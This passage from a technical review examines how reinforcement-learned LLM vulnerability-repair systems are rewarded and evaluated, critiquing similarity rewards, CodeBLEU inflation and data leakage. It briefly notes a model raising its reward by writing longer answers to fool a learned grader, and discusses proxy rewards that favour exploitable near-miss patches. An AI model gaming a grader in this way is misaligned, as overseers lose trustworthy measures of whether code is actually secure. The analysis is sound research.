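`mutex_lock` appears to release the lock automatically, although Islam and colleagues argue that the original code never releases it and so blocks later calls. TensorFlow's header file marks the class as `SCOPED_LOCKABLE` and describes it as imitating part of `std::unique_lock`, a standard C++ class that releases its lock when the object goes out of scope. LevelDB, a database library, has a lock class with the same mark, whose code releases the lock when the object is destroyed. In the TensorFlow function, the `mutex_lock` object goes out of scope at the inner closing brace, just before the added line.

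The added line therefore does not repair anything. If `mutex_unlock` is not a defined type, the program will not compile. If it is defined and does what its name suggests, it releases a lock that the function no longer holds. Another thread may have taken the lock by then, and releasing it could let two threads change the session at once. LLVM's documentation lists double unlocks among the errors that the Clang compiler's thread-safety analysis detects.

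Islam and colleagues also discuss removing the line that takes the lock. They say this would be a simple solution to the race condition but would reduce functionality, and they credit reinforcement learning with avoiding it. Removing the lock would actually create a race condition, so keeping it was right. Judging by the printed code, however, the unchanged function is better than either edit. Their account of the flaw is also inconsistent, because it first describes an integer overflow in a loop that adds up values, and the printed function has no such loop.

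The second function copies an IPv6 address from one place in memory to another. The reinforcement-learned model put the copy inside a condition:

```c
if (dest != src && src != NULL) {
    memcpy(dest, src, sizeof(struct in6_addr));
}
```

Islam and colleagues describe the flaw as a buffer overflow, caused by copying without checking the sizes of the source and destination. The condition tests whether the two pointers differ and whether the source pointer is null (points to nothing), but it checks neither size. The function still copies all 16 bytes of an IPv6 address, so a smaller destination would overflow.

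The check does prevent a different flaw, a crash when the source pointer is null. If that was the real vulnerability, the model fixed it and Islam and colleagues mislabeled it. A null destination pointer would still crash the program.

This case is also the best evidence for the researchers' original argument. The supervised model returned the vulnerable function unchanged, the failure they had predicted for supervised fine-tuning, while the reinforcement-learned model added a useful check. But they chose the example themselves and do not report how often either model returned its input unchanged. That count would have been easy to make and would have tested the argument much better than BLEU.

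The third function reads a reply from memcached, a server that stores data in memory for quick access. Both models deleted its last two statements:

```c
if (memcached_fatal(rc) && rc != MEMCACHED_TIMEOUT)
    memcached_io_reset(instance);
```

These lines reset the connection after any fatal error except a timeout. Islam and colleagues say that this error handling may not run as expected and could leave the system in an inconsistent state. With the lines deleted, it never runs, so unless other code resets the connection, part of a failed reply could remain in the buffer and the program could mistake it for the answer to its next request.

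The human developers may have had a good reason for the deletion, such as moving the reset into another function. Islam and colleagues note that the repair is hard to understand because the model does not see any other function. This also makes it surprising that both models found the same deletion. The random split may have left a similar function in the training data, which could explain the match.

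Islam and colleagues conclude from these cases that reinforcement learning does better when a repair must add lines and about the same when it must remove them. That fits a reward based on recall, which hardly penalises additions. The cases are weaker evidence of improved security. One added line is useless or harmful, another prevents a crash but not the stated overflow, and the effect of the deletion depends on code outside the function.

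### SecRepair, a system often confused with SecureCode

Several of the same researchers described another system, SecRepair, in the same month, in *LLM-Powered Code Vulnerability Repair with Reinforcement Learning and Semantic Reward* (Islam, Khoury and colleagues, 2024). They used cross-entropy to train it to repair vulnerabilities and reinforcement learning only to train it to write code comments, although the paper's title suggests that they trained repair the same way as SecureCode.

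SecRepair is also based on CodeGen2 and performs four tasks: identifying vulnerable code, repairing it, describing the flaw, and shortening that description into a comment of one to three lines. The training set, InstructVul, has 18,086 entries, with repaired code from VulDeeLocator. For the last task, PPO training uses BERTScore to reward comments that are close to the reference comment. Both comments are English text, which BERTScore was designed to compare.

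On repair, the 7B version of SecRepair scored 0.82 in BLEU and 0.98 in Rouge-L. The supervised 7B model in the SecureCode paper, trained from the same base model and also with cross-entropy, scored 0.80 and 0.81. Differences in data and training make the two hard to compare directly, but the 0.17 gap in Rouge-L between these supervised models is more than twice the 0.07 that reinforcement learning added to SecureCode's score at that size. Data and settings may therefore affect such scores as much as the choice of reward.

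For the comments, the researchers also asked their own developers and security experts to rate the output from 1 to 5:

| Model size | Training | BLEU | Rouge-L | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Supervised | 0.57 | 0.90 | 3 |
| 1B | Reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 0.65 | 3 |
| 3.7B | Supervised | 0.47 | 0.72 | 3 |
| 3.7B | Reinforcement learning | 0.53 | 0.70 | 4 |
| 7B | Supervised | 0.54 | 0.67 | 3 |
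| 7B | Reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 0.72 | 5 |

The SecRepair paper describes a consistent improvement, but both overlap scores fell for the 1B model. The ratings rose for the two larger models, which is some evidence that the BERTScore reward improved the comments, but the raters were not independent of the project. Clearer comments also do not make the repaired code more secure.

Two later surveys describe SecRepair differently. Masud and colleagues group it with SecureCode, which they call "PairCode", and say both systems reward repairs by using CodeBLEU and BERTScore to compare them with the reference patch. That fits one reading of SecureCode, but SecRepair does not use CodeBLEU, and its BERTScore reward never applies to code. They cite both systems as examples of proxy misalignment, where a reward based on overlap need not reflect correct or secure code. The warning is sound, but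 SecRepair's repairs are not an example of this problem.

Yang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair*, make SecRepair sound much closer to a system trained for security than the January 2024 paper does. They write that its reward combines unit tests, semantic similarity and a bonus for removing unsafe patterns, that InstructVul contains 36,000 examples, and that SecRepair fixed 58% of vulnerable functions. The reward in the January 2024 paper has no unit tests or security bonus, and its semantic-similarity reward applies only to comments. Neither the 36,000 examples nor the 58% figure appears in that paper. It does report a trial on open-source operating systems for small connected devices, but the trial tested SecRepair's ability to find vulnerabilities, not to fix them.

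Reuse of the name may explain part of the confusion. In September 2024, *Enhancing Source Code Security with LLMs* (Islam et al., 2024) used the name SecRepair for a system that generates code repairs that compile and work. Claims about that later system need checking against the September paper. For the January version, the repair results are evidence about supervised fine-tuning, and only the comment results are relevant to similarity rewards.

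## SeCuRepair: rewarding similar structure as well as similar text

SeCuRepair, which Yang and colleagues presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, is the strongest published case for a similarity reward in vulnerability repair. It avoids several of SecureCode's weaknesses. The reward compares the structure of the code as well as its text, the test functions come from software projects the model never saw in training, and four experts rated a sample of the patches. As with SecureCode, though, nobody attacked the repaired code to see whether the flaw was gone.

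### Reasons for comparing structure

Yang and colleagues reject three other ways to judge a patch. Running the code requires builds and tests, which large vulnerability datasets lack. Language models are unreliable judges because they often fail to tell a vulnerable function from its patched version. Text similarity, the reward in SWE-RL, penalises valid fixes that are written differently from the human developer's.

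The evidence against language-model judges dates from 2024, when Ding and colleagues found that GPT-4 did no better than random guessing on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, even when it reasoned step by step. Newer models may do better, and some developers already use learned judges. For example, Masud and colleagues cite Vul-R2, a 2025 repair system whose reward comes from a learned verifier instead of a reference patch.

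To show how much models can depend on wording, Yang and colleagues renamed the local variables in ten functions that earlier systems had repaired correctly. The systems then failed on 40–70% of the functions. One was the function for displaying network addresses, which needs a check for a negative length. VulMaster, an earlier repair system, added this check when the length variable was called `plenbytes` but inserted an irrelevant function call when it was called `nbytes`.

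The test had only ten cases, and one researcher judged them all. The systems had also learned by supervised fine-tuning, so the test does not show that a text-similarity reward would make a model equally dependent on names.

### The four terms of the reward

A patch that the parser cannot read scores zero. For any other patch ŷ and reference patch y, the reward is the mean of four similarities:

$$R = \frac{1}{4}\left(\text{BLEU} + \frac{|S(\hat{y}) \cap S(y)|}{|S(y)|} + \frac{|E(\hat{y}) \cap E(y)|}{|E(y)|} + \frac{k(\hat{y}, y)}{\sqrt{k(\hat{y},\hat{y})\,k(y,y)}}\right)$$

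S is the set of subtrees in a program's syntax tree, and E is the set of the program's data-flow links, so the first three terms closely follow CodeBLEU.

The new fourth term compares control-flow graphs, in which each node is a statement and each arrow leads to a statement that can run next. Computing the exact number of edits needed to turn one graph into another takes too long for a training loop, so Yang and colleagues use a faster approximation, the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel. Each node starts with a label. In every round, the algorithm combines each node's label with those of its neighbours, so the labels describe larger and larger parts of the graph. It then counts the labels in each graph and computes k from these counts. Dividing by the square root makes the score 1 for identical graphs.

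Added code does not in itself lower the syntax and data-flow terms because, as in CodeBLEU, they are divided only by what the reference contains. Every superfluous token lowers BLEU, which is divided by the length of the output. Extra statements also lower the control-flow term, because they increase k(ŷ, ŷ).

As an example, the table gives scores for three versions of the function `set_price` against the reference patch. The subtree counts exclude the leaves of the tree, following Ren and colleagues. The last column is the mean of the three terms shown.

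| Version | Secure? | BLEU | Syntax | Data flow | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check with `>` instead of `>=` | No | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Reference patch plus the line `prices[count] = value;` | No | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Correct check, worded differently | Yes | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The wrong operator leaves the function exploitable, but it lowers only the BLEU term and neither of the two structural terms. Operators are leaves of the syntax tree, and the syntax comparison omits leaves. The data-flow comparison is also unaffected, because the wrong operator doesn't change where any value comes from.

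In the second version, the added line writes past the end of the list. It lowers the syntax score only because it changes the three subtrees that enclose it. Ten such lines would reduce BLEU to about 0.34 but leave the syntax and data-flow scores unchanged.

The secure version scores lowest. The control-flow term is unlikely to change that, because the secure version's `if` leads to the assignment instead of a return, whereas the version with the wrong operator has a control-flow graph of the same shape as the reference's.

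Comparing structure helps most when two fixes differ in names or messages. Yang and colleagues show a repair of a TensorFlow function that used a pointer without checking whether it was null. The developer compared the pointer with `nullptr` and returned an error. SeCuRepair tested `!descr->fields` and returned a different error message. The two checks are equivalent, and a score based on structure rewards the match more than one based on text alone.

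### Testing on unseen projects

Many earlier repair systems split their data at random, which can put functions from the same project in both the training and test sets. A model can then succeed by memorizing a project's names and coding conventions. Ding and colleagues also found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in a widely used Big-Vul test set were exact copies of training functions.

Such leakage can account for most of a reported result. In *R+R*, Yadav and Wilson (2025) re-examined VulRepair, a repair model with a reported accuracy of 44%. Of the 1,615 distinct samples in its test set, 796 were also in the training set. Accuracy fell to 9% when Yadav and Wilson removed these samples from the training set and retrained the model, and to 13% when they removed the samples from the test set instead.

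Yang and colleagues removed this advantage by assigning all functions from a project's code repository to the same part of the data. They retrained three earlier systems with this split. CodeBLEU was 21–30% lower than with a random split, and the share of exact matches was 88–92% lower.

SeCuRepair's main data came from Big-Vul, with duplicates removed. For a second test, Yang and colleagues built PrimeVul-AVR, a set of 1,554 function pairs from PrimeVul that excludes every repository in the training data. These precautions make the results much better evidence that the model can imitate fixes in unfamiliar projects.

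Rewarding similar structure does not correct errors in the reference patches. Yadav and Wilson examined VulRepair's test samples for the ten most dangerous types of weakness and found that only 31% were both accurately labelled and complete. VulRepair's dataset combines CVEFixes with Big-Vul, which is also SeCuRepair's main source, so SeCuRepair may also have been rewarded for reproducing incomplete fixes.

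### Training and results

SeCuRepair starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-5-mini, a commercial model, first wrote an explanation and a patch for each training function. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the researchers kept only the 484 examples whose patches had a CodeBLEU score above 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples taught Qwen to explain the flaw before repairing it.

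SeCuRepair then trained the model with GRPO, using eight candidate patches per function. Training began with fixes that change one or two separate places in a function and gradually added fixes that change more. The input marked the vulnerable lines, so the model did not have to find the flaw.

| System | CodeBLEU on Big-Vul | CodeBLEU on PrimeVul-AVR |
|---|---|---|
| FAVOR | 25.78 | 11.77 |
| VulMaster | 26.33 | 11.62 |
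| GPT-4o | 25.90 | 23.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised only | 29.62 | 25.92 |
| SeCuRepair | 36.13 | 31.27 |

SeCuRepair scores about a fifth higher than the supervised model on both test sets. The two share a base model, so a stronger base model doesn't explain the gain. Yang and colleagues also rebuilt VulMaster on Qwen2.5-7B, and the better of the rebuilt versions scored only 26.94 on Big-Vul.

But the supervised model in the table is not the one from which reinforcement learning started. It learned from 6,104 examples, while SeCuRepair's starting point had learned from the 484 selected ones and scored 27.57. The steps from there were:

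| Stage | CodeBLEU on Big-Vul | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning with explanations | 27.57 | |
| Reinforcement learning with BLEU alone | 31.95 | 4.38 |
| Structural terms added to the reward | 35.09 | 3.14 |
| Training ordered from simple to complex fixes | 36.13 | 1.04 |

About half the gain came from rewarding BLEU alone, which measures the kind of text overlap that Yang and colleagues criticise. They say the structural terms raised the score by 7.67%, but the rise from 31.95 to 35.09 is 9.8%. The 7.67% figure also appears in the 2025 version and fits the results there. That version's reward did not yet include control flow, and its final score was 35.42. The researchers probably forgot to update the figure.

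Adding control flow raised the final score from 35.42 to 36.13. CodeBLEU has no control-flow component, so this rise is slightly more independent than the others. But the rise is only 0.71 points, which random variation between training runs could explain.

Yang and colleagues also replaced one local variable name in each PrimeVul-AVR function with a random string. CodeBLEU fell by 14.75% for VulMaster and by 3.39% for SeCuRepair. This suggests that SeCuRepair depends less on names, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because VulMaster uses a different base model, CodeT5. Testing the supervised Qwen model on the renamed functions would have shown how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

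These scores are hard to interpret without a copy baseline, which is the score for returning the vulnerable function unchanged. For a typical function, that score should be well above 36 when compared against the whole patched function, so CodeBLEU probably compared only the changed code here. This would remove much of the credit for copying, but not the credit for near misses.

### Grading a model by the score it was trained on

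Three of CodeBLEU's four components (BLEU, syntax match and data-flow match) also make up three quarters of SeCuRepair's reward. They determine 75% of the CodeBLEU score with equal weights and 90% with the weights that Ren and colleagues recommend. A higher CodeBLEU score after training therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but it is weak evidence of better repairs and does not directly measure security.

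*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem metric interference and measures it in machine translation. One experiment used three automatic quality scores to select training data for copies of a small language model. Each score then gave its highest rating to the model trained on the data it had selected, even though the scores had never served as a reward. SeCuRepair has this kind of interference too, because it used CodeBLEU to select the 484 examples for its first training stage.

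In a second experiment, Pombal and colleagues used COMET, a neural score, to choose among 20 model translations of each sentence. For translation from English to Chinese, the average COMET score rose from 87.22 to 88.38, while BLEU fell from 44.46 to 40.21. COMET also became distorted relative to human ratings. Choosing translations with BLEURT, which correlates closely with COMET, inflated COMET for many sentences too. They conclude that a related score can be as misleading as the one used for optimisation.

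Grading SeCuRepair by edit similarity or BERTScore would therefore not solve the problem, since these scores also measure resemblance to the reference patch. But a gain can be real despite interference. In the data-selection experiment, most scores agreed that the selected data produced better models than random data, though they disagreed about which selection was best. Pombal and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so their results do not show how much of SeCuRepair's gain is inflated.

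### The human study

Expert ratings are a more independent measure than CodeBLEU. Yang and colleagues asked four people with at least two years of experience in software security and C or C++ to rate patches for 309 functions from PrimeVul-AVR. The raters didn't know which system had produced each patch. They compared it with the human patch on a scale from 1 ("not similar at all") to 5 ("exactly the same semantics").

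| System | CodeBLEU on PrimeVul-AVR | Mean rating | Rated 3 or higher | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulMaster | 11.62 | 1.99 | 20.1% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o | 23.41 | 2.63 | 49.8% | 16.2% |
| SeCuRepair | 31.27 | 2.83 | 57.9% | 17.8% |

The ratings put the systems in the same order as CodeBLEU, which supports the claim that SeCuRepair's patches are closer in meaning to the human fixes. Its lead over GPT-4o is much less clear among the best patches. SeCuRepair had 55 patches rated 4 or 5, and GPT-4o had 50, though SeCuRepair had more rated 5 (31 against 19). The paper describes SeCuRepair as "on par with GPT-4o" in the introduction but as superior in the results.

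The gaps between the systems also suggest that CodeBLEU overstates SeCuRepair's lead. From VulMaster to GPT-4o, CodeBLEU rises by 11.79 points and the mean rating by 0.64. From GPT-4o to SeCuRepair, CodeBLEU rises by another 7.86 points but the mean rating by only 0.20. At the earlier ratio, the rating would have risen by about 0.43. SeCuRepair's CodeBLEU lead is larger on Big-Vul, at 36.13 against 25.90, but nobody rated those patches.

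This pattern would be expected if training on CodeBLEU's components raised the score more than it improved the patches, but it could have other causes. The relation between CodeBLEU and the ratings may flatten at higher scores, and three systems are too few to tell. GPT-4o was also not trained on Big-Vul's patches, so it may have written equally good fixes in a style less like that of the dataset.

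The study cannot show whether reinforcement learning improved the repairs, because the experts did not rate any patches from the supervised Qwen model. Rating them would have been the most direct test of the reward. SeCuRepair's lead over GPT-4o could come from supervised training, reinforcement learning, or both.

Yang and colleagues had the experts rate each patch's similarity to the human patch, not its security, because verifying each repair would have taken too long. They call patches rated 3 or higher "workable drafts" for developers, which is a reasonable standard for a tool that only makes suggestions. But 124 of SeCuRepair's 179 workable patches were rated 3, the score for partial fixes that are incomplete or contain unnecessary logic. An incomplete bounds check can leave a function just as exploitable as before.

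The experts also noted excessive null checks among the common faults of patches rated 3. This fits the reward, since two of its four terms do not count additions. But Yang and colleagues do not report how often patches had this fault or whether supervised training produced fewer such checks, so the reward may not be the cause.

### Results by type of weakness

Yang and colleagues report large gains on some of the most dangerous types of weakness and conclude that the reward is highly effective at teaching the patterns needed to fix them. The figures could easily pass for the share of flaws fixed, but they are CodeBLEU scores:

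| Weakness | Functions | Supervised only | SeCuRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 2 | 0.201 | 0.430 |
| Cross-site scripting | 7 | 0.232 | 0.303 |
| Operating-system command injection | 9 | 0.165 | 0.160 |
| Use after free | 57 | 0.265 | 0.272 |
| Out-of-bounds read | 174 | 0.276 | 0.359 |
| Out-of-bounds write | 230 | 0.273 | 0.313 |

The most striking gain, on SQL injection (inserting hostile commands into a database query), is based on two functions. The gains on out-of-bounds reads and writes, where a program uses memory outside the space reserved for it, are better supported. The score barely changed for use after free, where a program uses memory it has already released. None of these figures measures how many vulnerabilities SeCuRepair removed.

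### The researchers' reply

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is a proxy that still depends on comparison with a reference and is noisier than running the code. They defend it as a middle ground that scales to datasets without working builds. They argue that their results confirm it guides the model toward effective repairs, and that the human study and case studies make up for relying on CodeBLEU.

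The point about scale is fair for training but weaker for evaluation, which needs far fewer runs. Out-of-bounds reads and writes account for 404 of the 1,554 functions in PrimeVul-AVR, and ARVO contains reproducible memory errors. Researchers could run both the supervised model and SeCuRepair on a sample of such cases, then replay the input that caused each crash, to see whether the model with the higher reward also removes more vulnerabilities.

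## SWE-RL, Nemotron-Cascade and AVIATOR: similarity rewards checked by other means

SecureCode and SeCuRepair evaluate their models mainly by resemblance to the reference patch, which is also what they train the models to increase. SWE-RL, Nemotron-Cascade and AVIATOR also train with similarity rewards, but their results are checked without using the reference. SWE-RL and Nemotron-Cascade repair ordinary software bugs, and hidden tests check whether the repairs work. AVIATOR inserts known kinds of vulnerability into code to build research datasets, and a formal verifier checks whether it succeeded. The similarity reward improved results on the hidden tests but made no measurable difference to the results from the formal verifier.

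### SWE-RL: text similarity judged by hidden tests

Wei and colleagues released SWE-RL in February 2025 and later presented it at the NeurIPS conference. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to fix reported bugs. The model reads a description of the problem and the relevant source files, reasons in writing, and then proposes edits. For a proposed patch p̂ and a reference patch p, the reward is

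$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format} \\ \text{similarity}(\hat{p}, p) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The similarity is the *difflib* score of the two patches, not of the whole files.

The training problems came from pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code. A pull request that fixes a bug usually includes the bug report, the old code and the human fix, which is enough to compute this reward. Wei and colleagues collected about 11 million pull requests from GitHub and selected 273,000 bug fixes for training, without having to build or run any of the software.

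Training sampled 32 problems at each of 1,600 steps. These 51,200 draws covered less than a fifth of the selected problems, so the model had little chance to memorise individual patches. SecureCode's training, in contrast, went through its data 20 times.

Wei and colleagues tested the model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A repair succeeds if the tests that the bug broke now pass and the tests that already passed still do. The model never sees these tests, and a repair can succeed even if it looks nothing like the human one.

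SWE-RL solved 41.0% of the problems, but the reward was not the only reason. Although SWE-RL did not run code during training, it sampled 500 patches for each problem and then ran the project's existing tests, along with new tests the model had written, to help choose one.

A simpler experiment better isolates the effect of the reward. Wei and colleagues gave each model the files that needed changing. In every row below except the second, they took one answer per problem without running tests to choose it. The last column divides the share solved by the share with a valid format.

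| Model | Valid format | Solved | Solved, among valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B before training | 12.2% | 5.4% | 44% |
| The same, majority vote over 20 answers | 44.6% | 16.6% | 37% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% | 31% |
| Reinforcement learning, exact-match reward | 94.2% | 29.0% | 31% |
| Reinforcement learning, similarity reward | 95.6% | 34.8% | 36% |

Much of the rise from 5.4% to 34.8% came from learning the output format. The −1 penalty teaches the format directly, and supervised fine-tuning taught it just as well. The untrained model probably produced valid output mainly on the easier problems, so its 44% does not mean that it repairs code better.

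The last three models have nearly the same share of valid outputs, so format does not explain the differences between them. The model trained with the similarity reward solved 5.2 percentage points more problems than the supervised model and 5.8 points more than the model trained with the exact-match reward. The exact-match reward was 1 for a patch identical to the reference, 0 for any other valid patch, and −1 for a bad format.

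The exact-match reward did worse because few outputs earned it, and its average stayed close to zero until the end of training. Suppose 1 in 100 outputs matches the reference exactly. Then about 85% of groups of 16 contain no match. If all the outputs in such a group are valid, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. The similarity reward still ranks these outputs, so the model can learn from them.

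A difference of 5.8 points on 500 problems is 29 problems (174 against 145). If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 20. This calculation leaves out variation between training runs, and Wei and colleagues compared one model per reward.

The result is still the best evidence that a similarity reward can improve performance on tasks graded by tests. It also partly answers the worry that a wrong repair can outscore a right one, because correct repairs must have outscored incorrect ones within GRPO's groups often enough to improve the model on average. Yang and colleagues object that text similarity penalises valid fixes written in different words, but they measured their own reward's advantage in CodeBLEU, not in tests passed.

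### Nemotron-Cascade: comparing text with a model's judgement

If different wording is the weakness of text similarity, a grader that understands code should do better. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, tested this in a controlled comparison. They work at NVIDIA and trained general-purpose models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in a series of reinforcement-learning stages, each for a different kind of task. The last stage was bug repair, with this reward:

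$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the patch text matches the reference exactly} \\ 0 & \text{if the code is unchanged} \\ -1 & \text{if the patch cannot be parsed} \\ s(\hat{p}, p) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The explicit zero for unchanged code removes any reward for copying the input. To compute the score s, Wang and colleagues asked Kimi-Dev-72B, an open 72-billion-parameter model for software engineering, whether the two patches are similar in meaning, and used the probability it gave to "yes". This is still a similarity reward, because the grader compares the patch with the human one and nobody runs the code.

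For the comparison, Nemotron-Cascade trained an intermediate 14B model in four ways. The score s was either text similarity, as in SWE-RL, or Kimi-Dev's judgement, and each was used with and without a cut-off that replaced values below 0.5 with zero. Nemotron-Cascade then tested each model on SWE-bench Verified in two settings, giving it either the files that needed changing or four files selected by an automatic search. The model attempted each problem four times in each setting, and "Any of 4" counts a problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

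| Score used as reward | Correct files: average | Correct files: any of 4 | Searched files: average | Searched files: any of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.7% | 55.8% | 38.8% | 54.4% |
| Text | 42.6% | 57.0% | 41.2% | 54.0% |
| Text, with cut-off | 42.8% | 58.0% | 41.6% | 55.2% |
| Kimi-Dev | 43.0% | 58.6% | 42.3% | 56.4% |
| Kimi-Dev, with cut-off | 42.9% | 57.0% | 42.1% | 56.8% |

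Without the cut-off, Kimi-Dev's judgement beat text similarity in all four columns, but text similarity already gave about 70% of the improvement in the averages (0.9 of 1.3 points with the correct files, and 2.4 of 3.5 points with the searched files). With the cut-off applied to both, Kimi-Dev's lead in the averages shrank to 0.1 and 0.5 points, and text similarity was ahead by one point in one of the other columns.

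With searched files, text similarity raised the average by 2.4 points, but the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts fell from 54.4% to 54.0%. The model became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but it did not solve a wider range.

The cut-off improved the text-trained model in every column, and Wang and colleagues conclude that text scores below 0.5 give unreliable guidance. The evidence is thin, because the averages rose by only 0.2 and 0.4 points, or one or two problems out of 500, and sampling the answers again could easily change the results by that much. The cut-off made three of the four results slightly worse when applied to Kimi-Dev's scores, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that Kimi-Dev's low scores still carry useful information.

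After the complete repair stage, the final 14B model rose from 39.6% to 43.1% on SWE-bench Verified, and the two 8B models gained 5.2 and 5.6 points. These models used Kimi-Dev's judgement without the cut-off. The stage also trained them to work with longer inputs, so the gain does not come from the reward alone.

### Why low text scores are the unreliable ones

A patch that scores 0.95 must share almost all its text with the human fix, but a patch can score 0.3 in many ways. It could be a correct fix written differently, a wrong fix in the right place, or an edit to an unrelated part of the program, and the score does not distinguish between them.

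Part of a low score also comes from characters that match by chance. When *difflib* receives plain strings, it compares them character by character. The C statements `free(ctx);` and `return -1;` do different things, but each has 10 characters and *difflib* matches four of them: "re", "t" and the semicolon. Their similarity is 2 × 4 / 20, or 0.40.

GRPO trains the model on these accidental differences in score. If four candidates score 0.30, 0.34, 0.36 and 0.40, the candidate at 0.30 may be the only correct one, but the update discourages it most. With a cut-off at 0.5, all four score zero, so the model learns nothing from the group, which is better than learning from noise.

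The cut-off helps less when one candidate is above the line. Take the function `set_price` again, with similarity computed on the added lines alone. The check with the wrong operator scored 0.92, the secure check in different words scored 0.48, and unchanged code scored 0. For a group with two unchanged copies, the advantages are:

| Candidate | Secure? | Advantage without cut-off | Advantage with cut-off |
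|---|---|---|---|
| Check with `>` instead of `>=` | No | +1.49 | +1.73 |
| Correct check, worded differently | Yes | +0.34 | −0.58 |
| Unchanged copy | No | −0.91 | −0.58 |
| Unchanged copy | No | −0.91 | −0.58 |

Here the cut-off makes the reward worse for security. The secure fix scores just under 0.5, so the update discourages it as strongly as returning the vulnerable code. It also reinforces the exploitable near miss even more strongly. A cut-off filters out noise among low scores, but the near misses that matter most for security score high.

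### Choosing a model as the grader

A grader like Kimi-Dev could in principle detect that `>` leaves a gap, but Wang and colleagues did not test it on security fixes. GPT-4 failed to tell vulnerable functions from patched ones, which is a reason to test such a grader before relying on it, although GPT-4 had no human fix to compare with.

A model can also exploit a learned grader. Wang and colleagues compared graders of different sizes in an earlier training stage for general chat, where the grader predicts which response people would prefer. The model trained with a 7B grader raised its reward by writing longer answers, while length stayed much more stable with a 72B grader. Those graders did a different job from Kimi-Dev's, so a size that is safe for chat may not be safe for code.

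A grader also needs to be tested on more than whether it can pick the best of several patches. *SWE-RM*, a study of software engineering graders that do not run code, reports that two graders almost equally good at selecting solutions can give very different results in reinforcement learning. It finds that training also depends on how accurately the grader separates right answers from wrong ones and how well its scores match the actual probability of success.

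A small example shows why. Suppose two correct patches and two wrong ones get these scores:

| | Correct patch 1 | Correct patch 2 | Wrong patch 1 | Wrong patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Grader B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Both graders select correct patch 1, so they are equally good at choosing a repair. In GRPO, however, grader A gives both correct patches positive advantages, while grader B gives correct patch 2 an advantage of −1.69 and both wrong patches positive advantages. A similarity score can likewise select a correct patch and still reward wrong ones in training, because GRPO uses the whole ranking and not only the top patch.

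### Training on test results instead

Wang and colleagues justify their reward by the scale it allows. SWE-RL had 273,000 problems to draw on. Earlier projects rewarded models for passing tests, which meant running each patch in its own container (an isolated copy of the software and everything it needs). Wang and colleagues say managing so many containers had limited those projects to about 10,000 distinct problems.

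Training on test results can reach about the same level with less data. *BoostAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on problems with working test environments. It first fine-tuned the model on patches from Claude 3.5 Sonnet that passed every test. Although Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a strong commercial model, only about 35% of its patches passed.

Li and colleagues then sampled four patches per problem from the fine-tuned model, ran the tests, and trained two graders on the results. One grader predicts how good a whole patch is. The other uses error reports from failed tests to estimate which changed lines were responsible for the result. They then used both graders in reinforcement learning.

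| System | Size | Main training signal in reinforcement learning | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RL | 70B | Text similarity | 41.0% |
| BoostAPR | 32B | Graders trained on test results | 40.7% |
| DeepSWE | 32B | Test results | 42.2% |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 14B | Similarity judged by Kimi-Dev | 43.1% |

The four scores are within 2.4 points of each other, so similarity rewards are at least competitive on this benchmark. The table cannot show which reward is better, because the systems also differ in base model, training data and how they search for and select patches. BoostAPR's 22.9-point gain over its base model does not measure the effect of its reward either, because it includes the effect of the supervised stage. A fair comparison would train the same model on the same problems once with each reward.

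### AVIATOR: CodeBLEU judged by a formal verifier

None of those scores measures security. The closest test of a similarity reward against a security property uses the reverse task, where a model turns secure code into vulnerable code. Researchers do this to create training data for vulnerability detectors, because collections of real vulnerabilities are small and often mislabelled.

*AVIATOR* (Lbath, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a workflow of 13 components, nine of them language-model agents and four ordinary programs. The workflow analyses a secure function, edits it to introduce a specified type of weakness, and reviews the edit, trying again if the weakness seems to be missing. Lbath and colleagues fine-tuned only the editing component, which uses Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

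They trained it on 3,789 pairs of functions from PrimeVul, with the patched function as the input and the original vulnerable function as the reference. They trained one version with supervised fine-tuning and another with GRPO, using CodeBLEU as the reward and comparing four candidates for each function.

Lbath and colleagues judged success with ESBMC, a formal verifier. It examines the possible executions of a program, up to a set length, and looks for one that breaks a safety rule, such as reading past the end of an array. Its verdict does not depend on what the reference looks like. They ran it on edited versions of 34 small test programs from SARD, a US government collection, and 38 synthetic C programs from FormAI, which are more complex. The workflow processed each program five times, and the numbers in brackets are standard deviations across those runs, in percentage points.

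| Editing component | FormAI | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 85% (4) | 94% (3) |
| GRPO with CodeBLEU | 84% (1) | 94% (0) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 91% (1) | 95% (2) |

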